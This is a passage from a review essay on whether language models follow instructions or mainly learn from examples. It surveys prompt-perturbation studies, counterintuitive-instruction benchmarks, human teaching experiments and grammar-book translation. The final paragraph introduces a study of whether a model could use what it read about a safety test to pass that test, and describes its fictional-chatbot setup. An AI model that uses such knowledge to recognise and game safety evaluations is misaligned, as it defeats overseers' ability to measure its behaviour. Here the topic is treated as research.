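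The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. Models often learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a correct instruction that used "cat" for yes and "dog" for no. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's score by 22 percentage points.

Labelled examples can teach a task without any help from the instruction, so tests without examples better show whether a model uses the instruction. Only the T0 models did much better than guessing in those tests. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only one to do significantly better with correct instructions than with every other kind of template. Yet it scored 78% with a template that asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the correct instructions. A model that followed that template would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences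 were grammatical and it would have answered "yes" every time.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with an irrelevant instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on crowd workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that it was wrong. When the prompt contained an irrelevant complaint about English inflections, people answered the inference questions correctly 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. People fall back on the obvious task when an instruction is useless, so a model that does the same has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

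To test misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the instructed task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one example, they gave the model a passage stating that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, then asked whether the passage shared many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but a model that performs inference instead will answer no, because the passage does not support the sentence.

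People generally did the task they were given. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, tended to perform inference whatever the task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people but inconsistent. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the inference answer every time, which people never did. The experiment covers only inference, which may be an unusually natural default when a prompt contains two sentences.

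### Damaged and swapped definitions

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022), Gu, Zhao and colleagues applied similar tests to longer instructions. They fine-tuned T5 on the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, then altered the definitions of the unseen test tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers the 3-billion-parameter model got exactly right in five of the task categories.

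| Task category | Correct definition | Definition with its words shuffled | Another task's definition | Correct definition and two demonstrations | Another task's definition and two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a question is answerable | 49.8 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Type of remark in a dialogue | 43.2 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
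| Word analogies | 19.7 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Inference | 40.1 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 46.6 | 28.3 |

Without demonstrations, the wrong definition reduced scores almost to zero. A model that ignored definitions would have kept its score, and one that guessed among the right labels would have scored far above 3% on the classification tasks, so the definitions determined at least the kind of output the model produced. Smaller changes did less harm. Deleting five to ten words lowered the inference score from 40.1 to 34.9, and reordering the sentences made almost no difference.

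With two demonstrations in the prompt, the wrong definition hurt performance much less. Gu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations with a random instruction mostly work better than a correct instruction alone, but this was true in only three of the six categories they scored by exact match. It is also unclear what a model should do when a definition contradicts its demonstrations, and many people would trust the demonstrations.

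The definition also matters less when the task is obvious from the demonstrations. Given two demonstrations, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 87.8 on correcting grammar with the right definition and 86.3 with a wrong one. A faulty sentence followed by a corrected copy makes the task clear, and even repeating the faulty sentence earns a high ROUGE-L score. On classifying remarks in a dialogue, where the categories are set by convention, the wrong definition lowered the same model's score from 63.1 to 38.0.

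Both models also had trouble with an unfamiliar style of instruction. They were trained on paragraph-long definitions, then tested on short prompts without demonstrations. When asked for the first letter of a word, the smaller model was right 1% of the time and the larger one 46%.

### Training without the definitions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions after changing the task definitions. They reduced each definition to a list of the allowed labels for classification tasks and removed it for tasks that involve writing text. The model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained and tested with full definitions, although it should have done badly if instruction tuning teaches models to follow definitions.

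Another experiment used training demonstrations with the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference. With 200 or more, correct demonstrations had a slight advantage.

A baseline that picked one of the allowed labels at random scored 42.6% on the unseen classification tasks. The untuned T5 scored about 13%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were allowed labels. Training on one example from each task raised that share to 97% and the score to 43%, no better than random guessing. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%. Most of the improvement over the untuned model therefore came from learning which outputs are allowed.

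Wang and colleagues attributed T0's poor score on Super-NaturalInstructions to the style of its training prompts, but its frequent failure to use the required output format also helps to explain the score. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers on the classification tasks were allowed labels. When they restricted T0 to those labels, its score on these tasks rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, above that of their own instruction-tuned T5.

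In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of a task definition matter. They labelled the kinds of content in every definition in the English part of the dataset, then retrained the models with one kind removed at a time. These are the ROUGE-L scores of a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on held-out tasks.

| What the definitions contained | All tasks | Classification | Writing text |
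|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Everything except descriptions of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Everything except secondary details | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Everything except information about labels | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| The same words in random order | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Only the task's category, subject, type of reasoning and labels | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| Nothing | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

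Without the information about labels, the rest of the definition did not improve the model's performance. Removing the secondary details lowered this larger model's score by about 1.5 points but did not lower the scores of smaller models, which suggests that larger models use more of the definition.

Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions automatically. Their program deleted each phrase in turn and restored it if the model's score on 100 labelled examples fell. With only 41% of the original text left, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on other examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions were often ungrammatical, and often lacked even the main verb of the instruction. They kept 80% of the sentences that explained the labels, but only about a third of the descriptions of the input.

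### How far the evidence for format learning goes

These results support the view that instruction tuning mainly taught such models what answers should look like. If a model performs about as well with a list of labels as with a full definition, it can't be relying much on the rest of the definition. Training on wrong answers would also hurt performance more if the model were learning how each task relates inputs to outputs.

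However, nearly all the prompts in the two training studies also contained one or two demonstrations, so the model could still work out the task when Kung and Peng removed a definition. Their results therefore show that a definition adds little to demonstrations for these models, not that models can't follow definitions. Gu and colleagues showed that the choice of definition mattered a great deal when there were no demonstrations.

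"Information about labels" also covers more than format. Yin and colleagues separated the list of labels from the sentences that explain what each label means. Removing the list had no effect when the labels had appeared in training, but removing the explanations lowered scores on those tasks by 13 points. "Yes" can mean that a question is answerable in one task and that two sentences agree in another, and the explanation is the part of the definition that specifies which meaning applies. A model that uses the explanation is therefore following the instruction in an important respect. Similarly, a category such as "textual entailment" names the task in only two words. Descriptions of the input are less useful because the model already has the input.

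The models were also small by later standards, with at most 11 billion parameters in the studies of full definitions. Kung and Peng included one newer model, Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the outputs of a larger OpenAI model. When Alpaca had no further training on the benchmark, removing the definitions lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even with a demonstration in the prompt. Kung and Peng note that instruction-following ability may also come from pretraining, which their experiments did not examine.

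### Instructions to give the wrong answer

Newer tests separate task competence from instruction following by giving models instructions that conflict with their training. Task competence is the ability to do the usual task, such as picking the right answer to a question. Instruction following is the ability to carry out the prompt's instruction, even if it is to pick a wrong answer. On an ordinary test, a model with only task competence looks as good as one with both abilities.

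*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received the same inputs with an ordinary instruction and with an unusual one. The unusual instructions were to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

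Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. If $y$ is the usual correct answer, $\hat y^{\text{s}}$ the model's output under the ordinary instruction and $\hat y^{\text{ns}}$ its output under the unusual one, the rate is

$$P(\hat y^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat y^{\text{s}} = y).$$

This rate is how often the model still gives the usual answer when told not to. It includes only questions the model can answer, so a model can't get a low rate just by lacking knowledge. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions about a passage and for film reviews.

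| Model size | Passage questions: ordinary accuracy | Passage questions: failure rate | Film reviews: ordinary accuracy | Film reviews: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

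When told to give a wrong answer, the smallest models almost always gave the right one, while the largest almost always gave a wrong one as told. A model that answered at random would fail, by giving the right answer, 25% of the time on the passage questions, which have four options, and 50% of the time on the reviews. The 9-billion-parameter model failed at about these rates on average, but its rate varied widely between wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points on the reviews and 47 points on a set of financial news sentences. If the researchers had tested only one wording, they could have concluded either that this model follows such instructions or that it doesn't.

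The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. If the answer is 12 and the model returns 17 instead of 24, it has not followed the instruction, but the failure rate doesn't count this. The smallest models also solved very few of the problems in MultiArith, one of the arithmetic datasets, so the 2-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 21.5% there is based on about eleven problems. The largest model solved 97% of the MultiArith problems, but its failure rate was 17.7%, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model, so larger models do not always have lower failure rates.

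### Other conflicts with training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of unusual requests, with 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks for an explanation with one spelling mistake in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. A third asks the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. Other language models graded the answers and, after the researchers refined the grading, agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

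OpenAI's o3 had the best English score, 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. Both models are now old. The models ranked differently on IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests such as length limits. One version of Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters and no reasoning step, came fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test. The researchers attribute such results to "cognitive inertia", the tendency of models to reproduce the conventions of their training data.

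Some low scores probably have causes other than the conflict with training. Placing an exact number of spelling mistakes requires control over individual letters, which is difficult for language models in any case. In one type of question, all four options are wrong and the model is supposed to object, although the prompt contains no instruction to check them. A model that picks an option may have missed the error or may have followed the apparent instruction too literally. The benchmark doesn't include ordinary versions of the same questions, so it can't show how much of each failure is due to the conflict.

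*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) compared how fourteen models did on the same task under different rules. The models read the commentary on a football shootout, with five shots for each team, and named the winner. In one altered version, a team scored by missing the net. In another, the team with the lowest score won. Each version requires the same amount of counting, so differences in accuracy should come from the change of rule.

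| Models | Ordinary rules | Misses score | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models without reasoning | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Seven more expensive models without reasoning | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These models are also old. Most of them clearly used the new rules. Hits and misses were equally likely, so about a quarter of the matches were ties. A model that always applied the ordinary rules would get only the ties right, scoring about 25% on each altered version. The weakest model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored 48% when misses counted, down from 81% under ordinary rules. It could have been applying the ordinary rule in some matches or just making more mistakes. Albright and colleagues found that models were less certain when they were wrong, but say this does not establish a bias towards the real world.

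They also report that adding three worked examples made nearly all the models worse. But they drew both the examples and the new test questions from the half of the questions that models had found hardest, which made the test harder. Accuracy fell from 96% to 85% even with ordinary rules, so the result is weak evidence that worked examples interfere with unusual instructions.

### Misunderstanding and habit

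If a model is told to answer incorrectly, for example, and still picks the right option, it may not have understood the instruction, or it may have understood it but failed to override a trained tendency towards right answers. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures do not show why models fail.

Testing the unusual part of an instruction separately could show whether a model fails because it doesn't understand that part. Suppose a model can solve an arithmetic problem and can double any number it is given, but returns the original answer when asked for twice the answer. It understands the request to double, so the trouble lies in combining the two skills or in overriding the habit of giving the usual answer. The study did not include this check.

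The models may also have failed because they had to answer immediately. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina switched reasoning off and took the model's answer from its first prediction, so the model had to find the right answer and then avoid or reverse it without writing anything down. Some of the smaller models might have succeeded with a few intermediate steps, as models did when weighing descriptions against demonstrations.

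*Inverse IFEval* also found that the same model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, did better on unusual requests with reasoning on than with it off. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model examine its habits before it answers. Reasoning could also help the model interpret the request or keep count of its deliberate mistakes.

Scores also varied by language. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning scored 58% on requests for deliberately wrong answers in English and 95% on the same type in Chinese. The model evidently understood this kind of request and could carry it out, at least in Chinese, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of its English failures unless its English was much worse than its Chinese.

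Invented words can also make a model rely less on habit. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT had to apply counterintuitive rules, such as one that reversed true and false. It got 70% to 80% of individual states right, where guessing would give 50% and ignoring the rule would give 0%, so it was using the rule much of the time. But its accuracy on whole steps was mostly only 10% to 20%, well below its level with normal instructions. Replacing ordinary language with a synthetic one helped more often than it hurt, perhaps because unfamiliar words evoke fewer associations from training.

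## The same task given by instruction and by example

Removing or altering an instruction can show whether a model uses it, but not whether examples would have worked better. To compare the two, researchers keep the task the same and change only how they specify it. Psychologists have run such comparisons on people, who already know how to follow instructions and learn from examples. Their results help separate the limits of language from the limits of particular models.

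### People following new instructions

Rapid instructed task learning is the ability to learn a new task from instructions, typically on the first attempt. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, argue that its most powerful form uses language, because a sentence such as "lift the red items" can specify an abstract task directly, while someone who only watches a teacher may need several examples to rule out other interpretations.

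A task is new to a person only once, so researchers can't measure first attempts by repeating it. Instead, they create many tasks and average over the first trial of each. In one design that Cole and his colleagues describe, each task combines three of twelve rules. For example, one task is to press with the left index finger if two words have the same answer to "Is it sweet?" According to *Cognitive Control*, people can respond correctly even on the first trial of a new combination. Like the coloured-block experiment with neural networks, this is evidence about new arrangements of familiar parts.

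People also need time to prepare for a new task. In *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* (2018), novelty hurt performance most when preparation time was short. People who set their own pace spent longer preparing for new tasks, which improved their performance. Some people cannot carry out instructions that they seem to understand and remember. Cole and colleagues describe this in patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

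Other animals are much worse at this. A macaque needs weeks or months to learn to respond when two stimuli in a row match, which a person can do as soon as they are told to. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, correctly carried out 74% of simple requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about the same as a two-and-a-half-year-old child.

*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that evolution biased people towards treating language as a guide to action, much as instruction tuning does for a language model. The paper offers predictions rather than new data. One of its main pieces of evidence is that children copy an adult's unnecessary actions while chimpanzees skip them, but such copying is learning from a demonstration rather than from instructions.

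Some experiments on "instruction" involve no stated rule. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, had 80 people learn which of four buttons went with each of four pictures. In the instruction condition, the screen marked the correct button. In the trial-and-error condition, people guessed and got feedback. In the observation condition, they watched a replay of an earlier participant's right and wrong guesses, with feedback. Participants did best after instruction and worst after observation. A picture with its correct button marked is an input paired with its output, so the instruction condition consisted of demonstrations. The pairings were arbitrary, so there was no general rule to put into words. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of being given correct answers over having to find them.

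### Showing and telling in a game

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) offers a cleaner comparison, in which people taught each other a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined the size of the value. The learner saw the colours and shapes but not the values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the values either sent written messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

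Some teachers could see the learner's screen as well as the values. Others saw only the values, so they knew which objects were good but not how those objects looked to the learner. The results cover 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Messages, teacher sees colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees colours and shapes | 98 |
| Messages, teacher sees only values | 59 |
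| Demonstrations, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player sees the values | 168 |

Learners did no better with messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes than with no teacher. These teachers gave advice such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help in the next round. But when such a teacher demonstrated the task by collecting the most valuable objects, the learner could see which colours and shapes to collect, even though the teacher couldn't see them.

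When teachers could see everything, the two methods produced almost equal scores, but learners learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations tended to value circles in general, which is enough for a decent score. Only learners who got messages from fully informed teachers gave enough weight to the best combination of colour and shape. A demonstration can't easily show whether the teacher took a pink circle because it was pink, a circle, or both.

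Three years later, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the rule in *Show or tell?*. Each object was now worth 1 or −1, depending on its colour, its shape and whether it was filled or hollow. A simple rule used one of these features. A harder one might make "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" worth 1. After ten rounds, the learners gave the value of all eight kinds of object.

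In the first experiment, with 416 people, language conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had only demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. In a second experiment, with 568 people, hiding the objects' features from the teacher badly impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration. When the rule was harder, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners, who had to work out the rule themselves, found the task difficult.

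Artificial agents show a similar pattern. Those in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) developed their own ways of teaching one another. Demonstration worked better than language on easy tasks but worse on hard ones.

All these experiments involve rules that are easy to describe in words. Sumers and colleagues point out that the balance may be different for physical skills, and that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport demonstrate constantly even though these fields have large technical vocabularies.

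### Puzzles solved from another person's words

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles specified by examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could convey these puzzles in words instead.

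One person, the describer, studied the examples and wrote down what the input would look like, how large the output should be and how to make it. The describer then had to solve the puzzle, and the researchers discarded the description if the describer failed. Another person, the builder, got the description and a new input grid, but no examples. The analysis covers 323 people and 400 puzzles.

For 354 of the puzzles, or 88%, at least one description enabled a builder to produce exactly the right grid. Several people had tried to describe each puzzle, though, and they could read earlier descriptions of it. Builders succeeded only about half the time on average, which is closer to what a reader can expect from any one description. Neither figure can be compared directly with results from examples. In an earlier study, most people easily solved over 80% of the puzzles from examples, but that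 study used only some of the puzzles.

The researchers labelled 532 phrases from the successful descriptions and found that direct commands were about as common as remarks on which ideas mattered and checks that a builder could use to confirm an interpretation. Describers also restated commands in other words. They apparently added these remarks, checks and restatements because they expected to be misunderstood.

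The researchers then gave the same puzzles to a program that searches combinations of 103 basic operations for a solution. For each of 183 test puzzles, the program had twelve minutes and could submit its three most likely solutions.

| What the program received | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Description only | 1 |
| Examples only | 18 |
| Examples and description | 16 |
| Examples and description, after extra training on artificial descriptions | 22 |

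With the same extra training but no examples, the program solved none. The descriptions contained enough information, since people had solved every one of these puzzles from them. But without example grids, the program could not test candidate solutions against them. It also treated each description as a paraphrase of a procedure, so it misinterpreted the remarks and checks. The gain from 18 puzzles to 22 is small, but it suggests that descriptions and examples complement each other. The description made the right operations more likely to come up early in the search, and the examples eliminated wrong combinations.

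### What prompts and labels contribute

Early experiments on language models measured the value of a prompt in labelled examples. In *How Many Data Points Is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), Teven Le Scao and Alexander Rush fine-tuned the same pretrained model in two ways. One version received each input inside a prompt and answered with an ordinary word. The other received no prompt and chose between numbered classes using a new output layer. They then worked out how many more labelled examples the second version needed to reach the same accuracy, which is the idea behind effective sample size.

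Using a prompt usually helped the model as much as adding hundreds of training examples, and on a large inference dataset it helped as much as adding about 3,500. But it made the model worse on a test of word senses. Some of the benefit came from letting the model answer with words it already knew from pretraining, rather than from its understanding of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick later found that the choice of those words mattered more than the instruction in the prompt.

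Demonstrations also convey less about the task than they appear to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random labels from the allowed set. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above accuracy without demonstrations. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing the allowed labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format, most of which a sentence or two could convey.

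Random labels are noise, though, and a model that can already do the task can ignore them. Reversed labels are a harder test because they follow a consistent rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight demonstrations with reversed labels. For example, every positive film review was labeled "NEG" and every negative one "POS". These are the results for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

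| Task | Accuracy with no demonstrations | Accuracy with eight correct ones | Accuracy with eight reversed ones | Answers that followed the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
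| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

A model that had learned the reversed rule would score close to 100% in the last column. Llama followed the rule on about half of the film reviews, no better than chance. The paper also reports that no answer was both correct and consistent with the reversed labels, which is true by definition because a reversed label is never correct.

Demonstrations raised accuracy on duplicate questions from 40.6% to 71.6%, even though every label was reversed. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that models can benefit from demonstrations without learning the rule they illustrate.

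Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations can only refine the meaning a label already has in such models. The experiment supports this only for small models and a few examples. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5 to 10 points with one reversed demonstration and by more than 40 points with eight, so the models might have adopted the reversed rule with more demonstrations. The prompts also began with an ordinary request to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicted the demonstrations. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues had found that much larger models could learn flipped labels.

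### Demonstrations of a false rule

Larger models have the opposite problem when they apply a demonstrated rule that they should reject. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 questions in which a false theory comes with consistent worked examples. In one, the writer claims to have discovered that the average net force on a moving object is

$$F = \frac{M V_f}{t},$$

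where $M$ is the mass, $V_f$ the final velocity and $t$ the time. Three examples apply this formula correctly. The question then asks for the actual average net force on a real object of 4 kg whose velocity rises from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons. Real physics uses the change in velocity, 6 metres per second, and gives 8.

The main score is the share of real-world answers among all answers that match either the real rule or the false one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of six leading models, at 55%. Kimi K3 scored 45%, Qwen3.8-Max 42% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Among base versions of Qwen3, increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters raised scores on an ordinary test of in-context learning from 45% to 72%, but lowered the share of real-world answers from 28% to 24%.

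The questions also allow a comparison between stating a rule and demonstrating it. Demonstrations influenced the Qwen3 base models much more than the written statement of the theory did. Removing the statement raised the share of real-world answers by 7.5 points on average, while removing the demonstrations raised it by 29.8 points. This difference may not hold after instruction tuning.

Some answers counted as errors may come from reasonable readings of the prompt. The force theory defines "motion force" as the actual average net force and is presented as applying to real objects, so someone who then asks for the actual average net force could want the theory's answer. The prompts don't say that the rule is false or that the model should ignore it. In Webson and colleagues' experiment, people did not treat irrelevant prompts as the researchers expected, so it would be unwise to assume that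 everyone would answer 8.

Training can change which answer a model gives. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on matched sets of prompts in which the demonstrated rule sometimes applied to the question and sometimes did not. The share of real-world answers rose from 24% to 37% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 21% to 43% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but did not rise for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first two models also improved at ordinary in-context learning. Symbol tuning, which replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that a model has to rely on the demonstrations, lowered the larger Qwen3's share to 8%, so training a model to follow examples more closely can make it worse at judging when to follow them.

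### Translating from a grammar book

A grammar book is about as thorough as written instructions get, so if a model could learn a language from one, that would be strong evidence that written explanations can replace large numbers of examples. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The models could use a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences.

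The scores below use chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. The person had learned Kalamang from the same materials.

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The next year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The result became a well-known example of a model learning a skill from written instructions.

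But a grammar book contains examples as well as explanations. It may describe how Kalamang marks possession and then give several phrases with their English translations. A model could learn a lot from the phrases without using any of the explanations. The human score also doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because the person had the examples too.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues compared the effects of a grammar book's explanations and its translated examples. They gave models the whole book, only the examples, or only the explanations. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had already seen in training. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model on the translated examples worked about as well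 as giving a language model the grammar book.

This is the best evidence that a long, accurate and expert instruction can add very little to examples. The explanations were relevant and well informed, and the experiment keeps the task fixed while changing only the form of the information.

Still, translation into or out of an unfamiliar language depends first on vocabulary, which consists of thousands of arbitrary pairings that no general rule can replace. A score based on shared characters also depends more on the right words than on the right grammar, so a translation with one wrong suffix loses few points, even if the suffix changes who did what to whom. Aycock and colleagues found that a summary of the language's grammatical features did help models with tasks that depend more directly on grammar, such as judging whether sentences were grammatical and labeling the grammatical function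 of each part of a word.

The models may also have failed to find the right explanation. Chen Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Read It in Two Steps* (2025), using Zhuang, a language of southern China. They divided its grammar into separate rules and matched each rule with test sentences, so they could test finding a rule separately from applying it. Finding the rule was a major bottleneck. When given the rule, models could apply it if it was simple but had trouble if it was complex. Rewriting the rules as short pieces of code helped with both steps and improved translation by 13.1% on BLEU.

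The Zhuang results suggest that the explanations in the Kalamang grammar book contained usable information and that the models' difficulty lay partly in the book's length and form. They don't overturn the Kalamang results, since anyone who uses a grammar book has to find the right page. Both studies used models that are now old, and a current model that can search the book, draft a translation and check it against the rules might make better use of the explanations.

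### Turning examples into instructions

If instructions and examples can specify the same task, a model should be able to convert one into the other. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) showed models five demonstrations and asked for the instruction behind them. The prompt described a friend who had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. From pairs such as "As soon as you can" and "At your earliest convenience", a model should infer an instruction to make the text more formal.

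The 24 tasks were simple and included making a word plural, finding a rhyme and adding two numbers. To score an instruction, the researchers gave it to InstructGPT without the demonstrations and measured how well InstructGPT did the task.

| Who wrote the instructions | Average score when InstructGPT followed them |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.5 |
| InstructGPT | 43.6 |
| People | 66.4 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT were the same size, and in-context learning from five demonstrations could reach at least 80% accuracy on most of the tasks. Doing a task from examples is evidently a different ability from describing it. Smaller versions of InstructGPT scored below 9, so training to follow instructions was not enough in a small model. The scores depend on the model that carries out the instructions, so even instructions written by people score well below 100. Since InstructGPT wrote some of the instructions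 and carried out all of them, the test may favour InstructGPT's phrasing.

A few examples can fit more than one instruction, as in the fourth-word task, but five were usually enough here for people to infer the right one. For all but one of the tasks, at least four out of five people described the task correctly. Honovich and colleagues expect detailed guidelines to be harder to infer, since five examples would leave many conditions untested.

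Ukyo Honda and colleagues applied the same idea to much larger sets of examples in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025). A model reads many worked examples of a task and writes a short summary of what they teach. The summary replaces the examples in later prompts. On difficult reasoning tasks, these cheat sheets worked as well as or better than the full set of examples, with far less text to process. They also matched a method that looks up the most relevant examples for each new question.

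A person can read and correct a cheat sheet much more easily than the pattern a model extracts from a hundred examples. But the method still needs those examples, so it does not show that an instruction could have replaced collecting them. It suits reasoning tasks, where many examples repeat the same few lessons, whereas a cheat sheet for Kalamang would have to contain most of the dictionary.

### Which tasks suit which form

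Language works best when a task has a compact rule and the learner already knows the words for its parts. People in Sumers and colleagues' game could use one sentence to convey a combination of colour and fill, while learners who saw only demonstrations tended to oversimplify it. Language lost this advantage when the teacher could not see colours and shapes, because the teacher no longer had the relevant words. The same could happen with a model if the instruction's writer doesn't know which features of the input matter, or uses terms that the model interprets differently.

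Examples work best when the task consists of many arbitrary pairings, as vocabulary does, or is hard to put into words. But the learner has to guess how far the rule extends. The learner may make the rule too simple, as people did in the game, or apply it where it doesn't belong, as models did with the false theories.

Instructions and examples often work best together, as they did for Wang and colleagues' models, because they tend to fail in different ways. Examples can show that an instruction is wrong or was misread, as in the Bayesian account, and a rule that fits the examples by accident will often contradict the instruction. The describers in the ARC experiment had to write their checks in words because they could not show the builder an example.

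Combining an instruction with examples helps only if the examples are correct and the learner uses both. When the examples' labels were reversed, Llama's accuracy on film reviews fell to chance, even though the instruction above them was clear.

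## Instructions absorbed during training

The language models described so far had the instructions in their prompt while they did the task. In a harder test, the instruction appears only in the training text. Researchers fine-tune a model on the instruction, without any demonstrations of that task, and later give it an input with no instruction to see whether it can do the task.

Absorbing an instruction during training is closer to learning in the ordinary sense than following one in a prompt. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, whereas a model trained on an instruction has to store it, recall it at the right moment and act on it. The model would also no longer need to process the instruction with every input. But there is little reason to expect ordinary training to make a model follow the instruction. Fine-tuning on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" makes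 a model more likely to write that sentence, but doesn't reward it for answering in German.

### Fictional chatbots

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether a model could use what it had read about a safety test to pass the test. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The test prompt named a chatbot and gave an input, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would, without reasoning first.

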